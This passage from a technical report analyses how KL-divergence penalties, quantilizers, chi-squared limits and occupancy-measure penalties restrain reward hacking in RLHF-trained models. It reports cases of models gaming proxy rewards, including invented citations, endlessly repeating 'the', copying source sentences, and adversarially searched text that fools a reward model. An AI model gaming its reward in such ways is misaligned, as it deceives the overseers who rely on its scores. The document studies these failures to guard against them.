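Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in many of these experiments, has its own limit on policy changes, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. PPO collects a batch of responses, updates the policy on them several times, and then collects a new batch. During these updates, it compares the current policy with the one that generated the batch. Once a token's probability has risen by more than a set fraction, raising it further doesn't improve the training objective.

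The comparison policy is at most one batch old, so this limit controls how fast the model changes but not how far it changes in total. If a token's probability could rise by 20 percent with each batch, it could grow from one in a million to nearly 1 percent after 50 batches.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, combines both limits in one objective. The clip is measured from the policy that generated the batch, and the KL penalty is measured from the reference policy. The method also drops some low-scoring responses from training when the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated them, as measured by another KL divergence. A reported KL figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the report says which policies are being compared.

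### What common estimates of the penalty optimize

Nobody can add up the divergence over every possible text, so training software relies on estimates. The log-ratio of each sampled token, described earlier, is known as K1, and the main alternative is K3:

K1 = ln(π/ρ)

K3 = ρ/π − 1 + ln(π/ρ)

If the policy gives two tokens probability 0.5 each and the reference gives them 0.25 and 0.75, K1 is 0.69 for the first token and −0.41 for the second, while K3 is 0.19 and 0.09. Both average 0.144, the true divergence, but K3 varies much less and is never negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that simple sampling estimates like K1 can even be negative overall.

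An accurate estimate of the divergence can still push the policy in the wrong direction. Many programs put the estimate in the loss, which training directly minimizes, instead of in the reward. They then calculate how a change in the policy would alter the estimate for the tokens already drawn, but ignore that the change would also alter how often the policy draws each token.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out the consequences. With K1 in the loss, the push averages exactly zero, so the penalty adds noise and no restraint, whatever the value of β. With K3 in the loss, training minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(ρ‖π). For a single choice, the best policy is then

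π(a) = β · ρ(a) / (λ − r(a))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The reversed penalty protects much less against rare exploits. In the three-response example with β = 1, invented citations would make up 80 percent of answers under the reversed penalty, compared with 11 percent under the intended one. If the reference produced them only once in a billion answers, the intended penalty would hold them to about one in eight million, while the reversed one would still allow about 80 percent. Training might never come across such a rare answer, but if it did, the reversed penalty would do little to discourage it.

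This is more complicated for language models because they make many choices in a row. Tang and Munos show that a token-by-token penalty in the loss does not account for how each token affects the divergence of later ones. With K3, the result does not match even the reversed divergence over whole texts.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested the combinations by training two open models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on math problems.

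| Estimate | Where it enters | Average push on the policy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | Reversed direction, token by token | Stable |

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used successor to PPO, popularized putting K3 in the loss. This version trained stably but produced worse models than the correct version, K1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B was on average 6 percent more accurate on mathematics and 19 percent more accurate on college science questions with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 16 and 4 percent. These experiments took their reward from an answer key, so they provide little evidence about how well either version restrains a model when the reward is flawed.

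Developers have begun to correct the estimates. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies K3 by the ratio of the current policy to the policy that generated the text, which restores the missing effect for each token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* keeps the value of K3 but uses the gradient of a third estimate, K2, which is half the square of ln(π/ρ). K2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient moves each token's probabilities in the right direction on average when the text comes from the current policy. Results from GRPO runs with the uncorrected estimate are therefore weak evidence about the penalty in the textbook objective.

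### The divergence of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling moves away from the reference ρ without any training. It draws n responses from ρ and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its divergence from ρ has a simple formula, which lets researchers compare it with reinforcement learning.

Suppose that no two responses tie and that each one is individually very unlikely. Let u be the fraction of the reference distribution that scores below a given response. For one random draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below a value u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the density ratio π/ρ. The divergence is the average of its logarithm, and since ln u averages −1/n for the best draw,

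KL = ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is about 1.84 nats, and for n = 1,000 about 5.91. Drawing 1,000 responses instead of 16 takes more than 60 times the computation and adds about 4 nats.

When responses tie or are individually likely, the formula gives an upper bound, because several values of u then belong to the same response and merging them cannot increase the divergence. In the three-response example, best-of-16 is only 1.42 nats from the reference. If the reference always gave the same answer, the divergence would be zero for any n.

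Best-of-n also caps each response's probability at n times its reference probability, because a response can win only if it is among the n draws. The KL figure doesn't show this cap. The cap gives best-of-n the same bound on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking of scores, so best-of-16 picks the invented citations 1.6 percent of the time whether the reward model gives them 6 points or 600.

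### Why developers added the penalty

Early uses of the penalty were meant more to maintain output quality than to prevent harm. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on existing melodies, kept a fixed copy as the reference, and rewarded a second network for following rules of music theory. Those rules capture only part of what makes a melody good, so the penalty helped preserve what the network had learned from real music and keep its melodies varied. Listeners rated the resulting melodies as significantly more pleasing than the original network's.

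*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to chatbots learning from a fixed set of recorded conversations. The penalty also kept the chatbot to replies like those in the recordings, which was useful because the chatbot's estimates of the value of unfamiliar replies were unreliable and often too high.

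Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a larger GPT-2. They used it to keep the output varied and to keep the policy where the reward model was valid. In the story tasks, they asked people to judge only style, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) likewise describes the penalty as a way to encourage exploration and prevent collapse onto one kind of summary. For InstructGPT, a model trained to follow users' instructions, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the per-token penalty as a way to reduce overoptimization of the reward model.

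Another reason to use a KL penalty is that it can stabilize training. Large systems often save time by letting the policy that writes the responses lag several updates behind the one being trained. When Shah and colleagues did this, a KL penalty stabilized runs that were unstable without it.

Of these reasons, keeping the reward model accurate bears most directly on safety, but the penalty still left some errors in place. Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty throughout when they trained summarizers from GPT-2, and the models still learned to copy. On news articles, 98 percent of the sentences in their summaries came straight from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84 percent of the time, probably in part because looking for copied sentences is a quick way to check accuracy.

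A programming error in the same project showed that a model can stay fluent without staying safe. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The model therefore kept writing natural language while it was trained toward the lowest possible ratings. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

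## Does a small KL divergence rule out serious harm?

Suppose the reference policy ρ copies the trusted people perfectly. A limit on KL(π‖ρ) then excludes anything those people never do. Cohen and colleagues call this direction of the divergence "safety-conscious". But the limit is much looser on things that people do very rarely, which include many serious harms.

### How common a rare harm can become

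Let h be a harmful action with probability p under the reference policy and x under the optimized one. Treating every other action simply as "not h" cannot increase the divergence, so

KL(π‖ρ) ≥ x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − p)]

*Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors* (2015) derives this bound for any event from a standard inequality about sums of logarithms. The two sides are equal when π keeps all the other actions in their original proportions. The largest x for which the right side is at most K is therefore exactly how common h can become on a budget of K nats. A simpler limit, slightly too generous, is

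x ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p)

As p shrinks, the exact limit approaches K/ln(1/p).

In the office example, the reference policy wipes the company's records once in a million tasks. A KL budget of 4.6 nats lets that probability rise to about 0.38. Wiping the records is then about 380,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 12.9. Multiplied by the new probability, it contributes about 4.9 nats to the divergence, and the other actions, now less likely, subtract about 0.3.

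A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also has a divergence of at most 4.6 nats, yet it wipes the records at most once in ten thousand tasks.

| Probability of the harm under the reference policy | Most that 4.6 nats allows | Most that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| 1 in a million | 0.38 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.25 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.18 | 0.0000000001 |

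Even if people do something only once in a trillion times, a policy within 4.6 nats of human behavior can do it almost one time in five. If losing the records costs 10 million dollars, the KL budget allows an expected loss of up to 3.8 million dollars per task, compared with 1,000 dollars for the quantilizer.

Spreading the budget over many tasks gives only limited protection. Suppose the 4.6 nats cover 1,000 tasks in total. Under the reference policy, the chance of at least one wipe in those tasks is about 0.001. According to the first row of the table, the optimized policy can raise that chance to 0.75.

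### Why the same number of nats means different things

The quantilizer caps every density ratio, so it also limits the average log-ratio, which is the KL divergence. But a limit on the KL divergence doesn't cap the individual ratios, because the average log-ratio can be 4.6 even when one action's ratio is enormous and all the others are below 1.

The forum post *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* proposes a KL "power budget" as an alternative to choosing q, and proves a limit on harm with the same kind of argument as above. But to match the quantilizer's limit of one wipe in ten thousand tasks, the budget would have to be about 0.00036 nats, nearly 13,000 times smaller than the quantilizer's KL divergence. Under that budget, the policy could not change the probability of any set of actions by more than about 1.3 percentage points, so it would be safe mainly because it would hardly differ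 from the people it copied.

A KL limit works like a cap in the special case where the log-ratio is almost always close to its average. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) shows that the divergence then limits how much more likely any event can become, apart from a leftover probability that the log-ratio is far from its average. In the office example, the log-ratio is 12.9 in 38 percent of tasks and about −0.5 in the rest. It is never near its average of 4.6, so the leftover probability is 1 and the bound is useless. A designer relying on this result has to check the spread of the log-ratio as well as its average.

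### Unlimited proxy reward for almost no divergence

The rare-event bound tightens as the budget shrinks, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some reward functions no budget, however small, limits the proxy reward. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error.

Their result depends on the upper tail of U under the reference policy, meaning how quickly very high scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

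e^(ct) · P(U > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every c > 0

In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of a value exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if U is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any budget, however small, some policy within the budget has an average proxy reward above M. Their proof moves a probability of c/t onto responses that score above t. This adds about c or more to the average score and costs at most about

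(c/t) · ln[1/P(U > t)]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t rises.

For example, suppose that V is negligible and that P(X > t) = 1/t² for t above 1. The average score under the reference policy is 2, and a score above one million has a probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that gives such responses a probability of 1/10,000 raises the average by at least about 100. The cost is

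0.0001 · ln(0.0001/10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.0018 nats

A policy that scores above one billion with a probability of one in ten million can raise the average score by 100 with a KL divergence of about 0.0000025 nats. If the tail were exponential, with P(X > t) = e⁻ᵗ, raising the average by 100 would require a divergence of at least about 95 nats.

Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models by applying the same shift to whole responses and then working out the token probabilities that produce it. This works because the tokens the model generates completely determine the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

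They also proved that if V is light-tailed, its average under the trained policy approaches its average under the reference policy as the divergence goes to zero. Training can then produce an enormous proxy reward with no real improvement, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. The name overstates the result, because the policy in this case ends up about as good as the reference, which is not catastrophic if the reference matches trusted people.

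The theorem is more worrying when the losses themselves are heavy-tailed. If a loss above t has a probability of 1/t² under the reference policy, then by the arithmetic above, a KL divergence of 0.0018 nats is enough to add 100 units of expected loss. In the discussion under *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, the researchers' forum post on the result, one of them wrote that KL divergence "basically does not restrict the expected value of anything heavy-tailed". Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading system could stay extremely close to human traders in KL divergence and still have a far larger expected loss.

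### What changes when the error is light-tailed

The contrasting theorem assumes that V and X are light-tailed and independent and that V has no upper limit. As the penalty coefficient β goes to zero, the average true reward of the best policy then grows without limit. (For a best policy to exist at every β, the tails have to fall faster than any exponential, as those of a normal distribution do.)

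Suppose that the true reward V is normal with a standard deviation of 2 and the error X is normal with a standard deviation of 1. With a KL budget of 4.6 nats, the policy that maximizes the proxy reward raises it by about 6.8 points. About 5.4 of those points are true reward, because V accounts for four-fifths of the variance in the proxy reward. The other 1.4 points are error.

Kwa and colleagues found the same contrast when they modeled optimization as conditioning on a score of at least t. If X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average of V returns to its original value as t rises, because a very high score almost always comes from one huge error and is weak evidence of quality. (The result requires slightly more than a heavy tail. When two independent draws of X have a very large sum, one of them must usually account for nearly all of it.) If instead the tail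 of X falls fast enough and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit.

A quantilizer also conditions on a high score, so this result describes a quantilizer as q goes to zero. The 1/q bound on expected harm still holds in that limit, but with heavy-tailed error the benefit disappears. At a fixed q, the policy can still do some good. In their forum post, the researchers recommend capping the density ratio, much as a quantilizer does, to address heavy-tailed error. Another option is a penalty such as chi-squared divergence, which weights large ratios much more heavily.

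A simulation in the paper shows that V can start to fall at a small KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues drew V and X from various distributions, kept the sample with the highest U out of n, and repeated this 100 times for values of n up to 65,536. With normal error, V kept rising. With lognormal error or moderately heavy power-law tails, V rose at first but, in five of six cases, began to fall when n was around 100 or 1,000, which correspond to KL divergences of only 3.6 and 5.9 nats. With one extremely heavy-tailed error distribution, V never rose significantly above zero.

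Best-of-n avoids the worst case of the KL theorem because it makes no response more than n times as likely. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that the proxy reward under best-of-n grows only as a power of ln n for a class of heavy tails that excludes power laws. That rules out an unlimited proxy score, but the simulation shows that the true reward can still fall.

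### Tests of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored three kinds of text:

- **Random text.** They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Pythia's scores looked roughly normal. Starling's were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, though another test was consistent with a light one.
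- **Sampled text.** They used Llama 2 7B-chat to write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens. Starling's scores were again roughly normal.
- **Searched text.** They used an automated search, originally designed to find prompts that break a model's safeguards, to look for token sequences that Starling scored highly.

The search found a text that scored about 2.6 points above the average for Llama's own output, but Llama had only about an e⁻¹³⁴⁰ probability of writing it. A policy that used this text 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only 0.026 points. If the divergence were limited to 4.6 nats, the text could make up at most about one response in 300. A KL limit restrains this kind of exploit fairly well because the text is so improbable.

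These results suggest light tails but can't establish them. An exploit that appears once in a million responses would have less than a 2 percent chance of appearing among 16,000 samples, yet a KL divergence of 4.6 nats could make it very common. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and a better search might find higher scores. A light-tailed proxy reward also doesn't guarantee a light-tailed error, although Kwa and colleagues consider exceptions unlikely. A reward model that accepts a finite number of texts cannot have a heavy-tailed reward, so the practical question is whether the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values.

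Later work hasn't settled the matter. Zhang and colleagues report that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated tails separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses to each, and found that they ranged from light to heavy. But they scaled scores to lie between 0 and 1 and called a tail heavy when many responses scored near the maximum. The theorem concerns a different property, so their finding is not evidence that catastrophic Goodhart occurs.

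### When the error depends on quality

The theorem about unlimited proxy reward doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward, but the reassuring theorem about light tails does. Kwa and colleagues give an example. Suppose the true reward V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exactly right when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, but has a normal error with variance 4 when V is inside it. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. Yet the average V of responses that meet the required score stays below 1 however high that score is, instead of growing without limit, because the highest scores come mostly from mediocre responses with large positive errors.

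In earlier experiments, heavy optimization of learned reward models reduced true quality, even though the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence explains this apparent conflict, but they also mention that the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependence directly. When the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, each extra point of proxy reward at high scores brings about

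(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

points of the goal. This is always positive if the goal varies more than the error does. It can be negative if the error varies more. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each additional point of proxy reward costs a quarter of a point of the goal, although both tails are light.

They also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. The goal is never negative and averages 1. If the error exceeds m with probability 1/m², the average goal among cases with a proxy score above m is also about 1/m², or 0.0001 at m = 100. If the probability is 1/m³, a lighter tail, the average goal at m = 100 is about 0.000001. Optimization here drives the goal toward its minimum, and faster when the tail is lighter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already distinguished cases where further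 optimization is useless from cases where it does harm, and proved that the tail of the error determines which occurs. The heavy-tailed example shows that the relation between error and goal also matters, so measuring the tail of a reward model's scores isn't enough to show that optimizing it is safe.

### Whether training would find such policies

Training may never reach a policy that gets a huge reward from very rare responses, even if one exists. Kwa and colleagues say that with a fixed penalty, the proxy reward and the divergence will more likely both grow, which could allow the true reward to grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed KL budget, or a β that developers adjust to hit a KL target. Once the average proxy reward is very large, a policy already at its KL limit can still raise it by making its exploits more extreme. It can free up divergence for this by letting the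 quality of its other responses fall.

A reader of their forum post objected that training has to sample extreme responses before reinforcing them, so developers should be able to spot them as outliers. The researchers accepted the criticism and now described such a policy as "difficult" rather than "impossible" to detect. They were still concerned that future training methods might optimize more effectively and be harder to inspect.

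The power-law example partly supports the objection. In 2 million responses from the reference policy, the highest score would typically be around 1,400, far short of a million. That score would stand out in a log where the average is 2, if somebody looked. But training changes the policy as it goes, so it can reach extreme scores in small steps if each step raises the score.

Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this by training Pythia 1B with PPO on a reward that contained a deliberate error. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward, then created a proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than normal. Later, its responses repeated the word a very large number of times, and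 the proxy reward passed one billion. The researchers caution that the result depends on training settings and that limiting the reward would have prevented it.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on scores raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the original sign. This made the tail of the score distribution heavier without changing which responses scored best. Under a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the model moved away from its reference, but the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

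In another experiment, they trained a model to attack a reward model directly. They gave the reward model the raw token codes without the prompt, which allowed nonsense to score well. The upper tail of the scores became heavier than that of a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's rating of the decoded text rose and then fell. This shows that a reward model's scores can look light-tailed on ordinary text even if a policy trained to find extreme scores can reach them. The theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy, so this experiment doesn't test it directly, and ordinary training doesn't bypass the text in this way.

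Developers can prevent unlimited proxy reward by clipping scores to a fixed range, but this can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system whose designers clip its profits and losses. All losses beyond the limit get the same score, so the system has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

Clipping does not solve the problem of rare harms either. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, β is 0.05, and the faulty check gives a score of 1 to wiping the records and 0 to everything else. The best policy then multiplies the odds of a wipe by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and wipes the records in more than 99 percent of tasks.

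## Do other measures of closeness protect better?

A designer who wants a stricter limit on rare harms than KL divergence provides has to choose which divergence to use and whether to apply it to actions or to occupancy measures.

### Total variation distance

Limiting total variation distance restricts how much probability can move, but not which actions it can move to. With a limit of 0.05, the optimized policy could wipe the company's records in 5 percent of tasks even if the reference policy never does. KL and chi-squared divergence would both be infinite in that case.

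Cohen and colleagues proved that under such a limit, the policy with the highest expected reward raises the probability only of reward-optimal actions, even if the reference copies the trusted people perfectly. Moving one percentage point of probability uses up the same amount of the limit whichever action receives it, so the policy gives all the probability it moves to the top-scoring action.

In the model that answers factual questions, for example, a total variation limit of 0.1 lets invented citations rise from 0.1 percent of answers to 10.1 percent, while thorough answers stay at 10 percent. The best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 has a similar share of invented citations, 11 percent, but also doubles the share of thorough answers. Total variation is therefore a poor choice when the designer fears that the highest-scoring behavior is an exploit.

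A very small limit does restrain every harm. With a limit of 0.01, wipes can happen in at most about 1 percent of tasks, but the policy also has to leave 99 percent of its behavior unchanged. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can be at a distance of 0.99 from its reference, and a limit loose enough to allow that would also allow wipes in 99 percent of tasks.

### Chi-squared divergence

The argument that limits a rare harm under KL divergence also works for chi-squared divergence. With p and x again as the harm's probabilities under the reference and optimized policies, the chi-squared divergence is at least (x − p)²/[p(1 − p)], so

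x ≤ p + √[χ² · p(1 − p)]

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never makes an action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so its chi-squared divergence is at most 99. Any policy with a chi-squared divergence of at most 99 has a KL divergence of at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The three limits are therefore nested, with the cap on density ratios the strictest and the KL limit the loosest.

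| Probability of the harm under the reference policy | Most that a KL divergence of 4.6 nats allows | Most that a chi-squared divergence of 99 allows | Most that a density ratio of 100 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 1 in a million | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.18 | 0.00001 | 0.0000000001 |

As p gets smaller, the permitted probability shrinks roughly with the square root of p under the chi-squared limit, but only logarithmically under the KL limit. In the office example, the chi-squared limit caps the expected loss at about 100,000 dollars per task, compared with 3.8 million under the KL limit.

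The difference is larger when developers use a fixed penalty. With scores clipped between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the best policy under a KL penalty wipes the records in more than 99 percent of tasks. The best policy under a chi-squared penalty with the same β wipes them in about 11 tasks in a million, because the density ratio grows linearly with the reward rather than exponentially.

Chi-squared divergence also helps with some heavy-tailed losses. It limits the expected loss to

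expected loss under ρ + √χ² · (standard deviation of the loss under ρ)

A limit on chi-squared divergence can protect better than a limit on KL divergence. If the reference policy's loss exceeds t with probability 1/t³, its expected loss is 1.5, and a policy within a chi-squared divergence of 99 from it has an expected loss of at most about 10. Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL limit allows an arbitrarily large expected loss in this case. But with a heavier tail of 1/t², the standard deviation is infinite, so the chi-squared limit doesn't bound the expected loss either.

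### Actions or states

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the choice between comparing actions and comparing states with a simulated patient who has type 1 diabetes. A policy decides how much insulin to give. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, but the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. A policy trained on this proxy can give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, so its action probabilities stay close to the reference's while the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure records how often each glucose level occurs, so a penalty on its divergence from the reference's detects the drift.

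*DICE* (2026), a paper on coordinating several language models, proves a limit on how fast such differences can add up. Suppose that two policies' action probabilities differ by a total variation distance of at most δ in every situation, and that a visit t steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as one now. If both policies run on the same random draws, they choose differently at any step with a probability of at most δ. Until they do, they stay in the same state. Their state occupancies therefore differ by at most

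γδ/(1 − γ)

For γ = 0.99 this is 99δ, so a difference of half a percentage point per step could change where the agent spends almost half its time.

A simplified version of an example from Laidlaw and colleagues shows why a penalty on actions can fail. An agent starts in a good state, and one action moves it permanently to a bad one. The reference policy takes that action in 1 percent of steps, and a new policy takes it in 2 percent. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the share of discounted time in the bad state rises from about a half to about two-thirds, yet the divergence between the policies is only 0.004 nats per step. If γ is 0.999 and the rates are 0.1 and 0.2 percent, the shift is the same size but the divergence per step is ten times smaller.

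If the proxy reward is higher in the bad state, any fixed penalty on the average action divergence eventually becomes smaller than the gain in proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues proved this for a broad class of divergences that includes KL, chi-squared and total variation, and for any increasing function of the average. For each such penalty, they constructed a task where some policy improves the penalized objective but has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

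The theorem concerns the average divergence per step, though, and limiting the total over the whole episode avoids the problem. In the example, the discounted total is about 0.13 nats for both values of γ. Limiting that total also limits the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, because grouping together histories that end in the same state can't increase the divergence. But the total also counts harmless differences in route. An assistant that always does two harmless chores in an unusual order uses up its allowed divergence, even though it reaches the same state as the clerks would.

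Occupancy measures can also understate a harm that takes only one step. Suppose clerks delete a crucial file in one episode in a million, and each episode has 1,000 steps. Deletions then make up one step in a billion. By the table above, a chi-squared divergence of 99 allows that share to rise to about 0.0003, or deletions in roughly 31 percent of episodes. The same limit applied to whole episodes would allow deletions in only 1 percent of them. A designer can avoid this problem by including "file deleted" in the description of the state, so that the measure counts every step during which the file stays deleted.

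For a chatbot that gives a single response, comparing actions and comparing states give the same divergence, because the prompts come from a fixed collection and the model can't influence which ones it gets. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this also holds for KL divergence when each token is a separate action, if the per-token divergences are summed, not averaged, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The two measures differ when an agent uses tools or holds a long conversation, because its actions then influence the situations it encounters next.

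### A lower bound on the true reward

The case for a chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures rests on a definition of reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The definition excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, but allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount in states and actions the reference policy never visits. It also sets a modest standard, since a policy that earns far less true reward than possible doesn't count as reward hacking if it beats the reference policy.

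Let ΔU be the improvement in proxy reward over the reference policy and ΔV the improvement in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

ΔV ≥ (1/r) · [ΔU − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. The proof looks at the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. This part has a variance of 1 − r² under the reference policy, and the chi-squared divergence limits how much a new policy can raise its average.

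For example, suppose the chi-squared divergence is 1 and the proxy improves by 0.9 standard deviations. If r is 0.8, the true reward improves by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If r is 0.3, the bound is −0.18, so the true reward might have fallen.

The bound leads to a training objective:

proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. A better proxy needs a weaker penalty. For a proxy with no correlation, the penalty strength is λ = σ, and no policy can score higher on this objective than the reference policy.

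If λ is large enough and training finds the objective's best policy, that policy is guaranteed to be no worse than the reference. The bound doesn't guarantee any improvement, though. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed a task where some policy beats the reference on both rewards, but no policy makes the bound positive.

A designer also has to know r, which can be very hard to estimate when disasters are rare. Suppose the value of ordinary office tasks has a standard deviation of 100 dollars, and the automatic check's score has a correlation of 0.9 with that value. The reference policy wipes the records once in a million tasks. Each wipe costs 10 million dollars but gets a score three standard deviations above average. With the wipes included, r is only about 0.006. A designer who examined 10,000 tasks would have a 99 percent chance of seeing no wipes, and would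 then estimate r at 0.9. The formula would give a λ of 0.44σ, when the correct value is almost exactly σ.

### Training with a discriminator

No simple formula gives the occupancy measure of a policy in a complex environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence from samples. Their algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and record the states and actions of each.
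2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell which policy each recorded state and action came from.
3. Use its output as an estimate of the logarithm of the density ratio, and calculate the chi-squared divergence from that.
4. Lower the proxy reward at each step by an amount that grows with the estimated ratio.
5. Update the policy with PPO.

They tested the method in five environments, including the traffic simulator from the start of this report and the glucose simulator described above. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out political costs. The fourth environment is a chatbot with 1.4 billion parameters, where a small reward model is the proxy and a much larger one represents the true reward. The fifth is a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

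The reference policies were only partly based on human behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues cloned the traffic reference from a standard model of human driving and the pandemic reference partly from real government strategies. But the glucose reference imitated an automatic controller, and the grid-world reference was a policy trained on the true reward, with random actions 10 percent of the time.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with each method at its best penalty strength. Higher numbers are better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

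| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

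Both penalties prevented most of the damage. The occupancy penalty also allowed real improvement in glucose monitoring, where no penalty on actions beat the reference at any strength. Nearly all of that gain came from measuring states, since a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9, while a chi-squared penalty on actions reached only −74.8. In the grid world, using chi-squared and measuring occupancy both mattered. Chi-squared on actions scored 6.24 and KL on the occupancy of states and actions scored 6.86, compared with 9.17 for chi-squared on occupancy.

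For the chatbot, only the choice of divergence could matter, and the main benefit of the chi-squared penalty was consistency. Another language model compared each trained chatbot's answers with the reference's. The five chatbots trained with a chi-squared penalty won between 52 and 54 percent of comparisons. The five trained with a KL penalty won between 12 and 54 percent, a wider range because one of them had learned to exploit the reward model.

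### Choosing the strength without seeing the true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that ORPO's penalty strength was chosen to give the best true reward, which a designer can't observe. In the full results for traffic, a chi-squared occupancy penalty at a quarter of the best strength gave a median of about −54,000, close to the result with no penalty. In those for glucose monitoring, only three of the seven strengths beat the reference. A designer who chose by proxy reward would tend to pick a weak penalty, because weak penalties leave more room to exploit the proxy.

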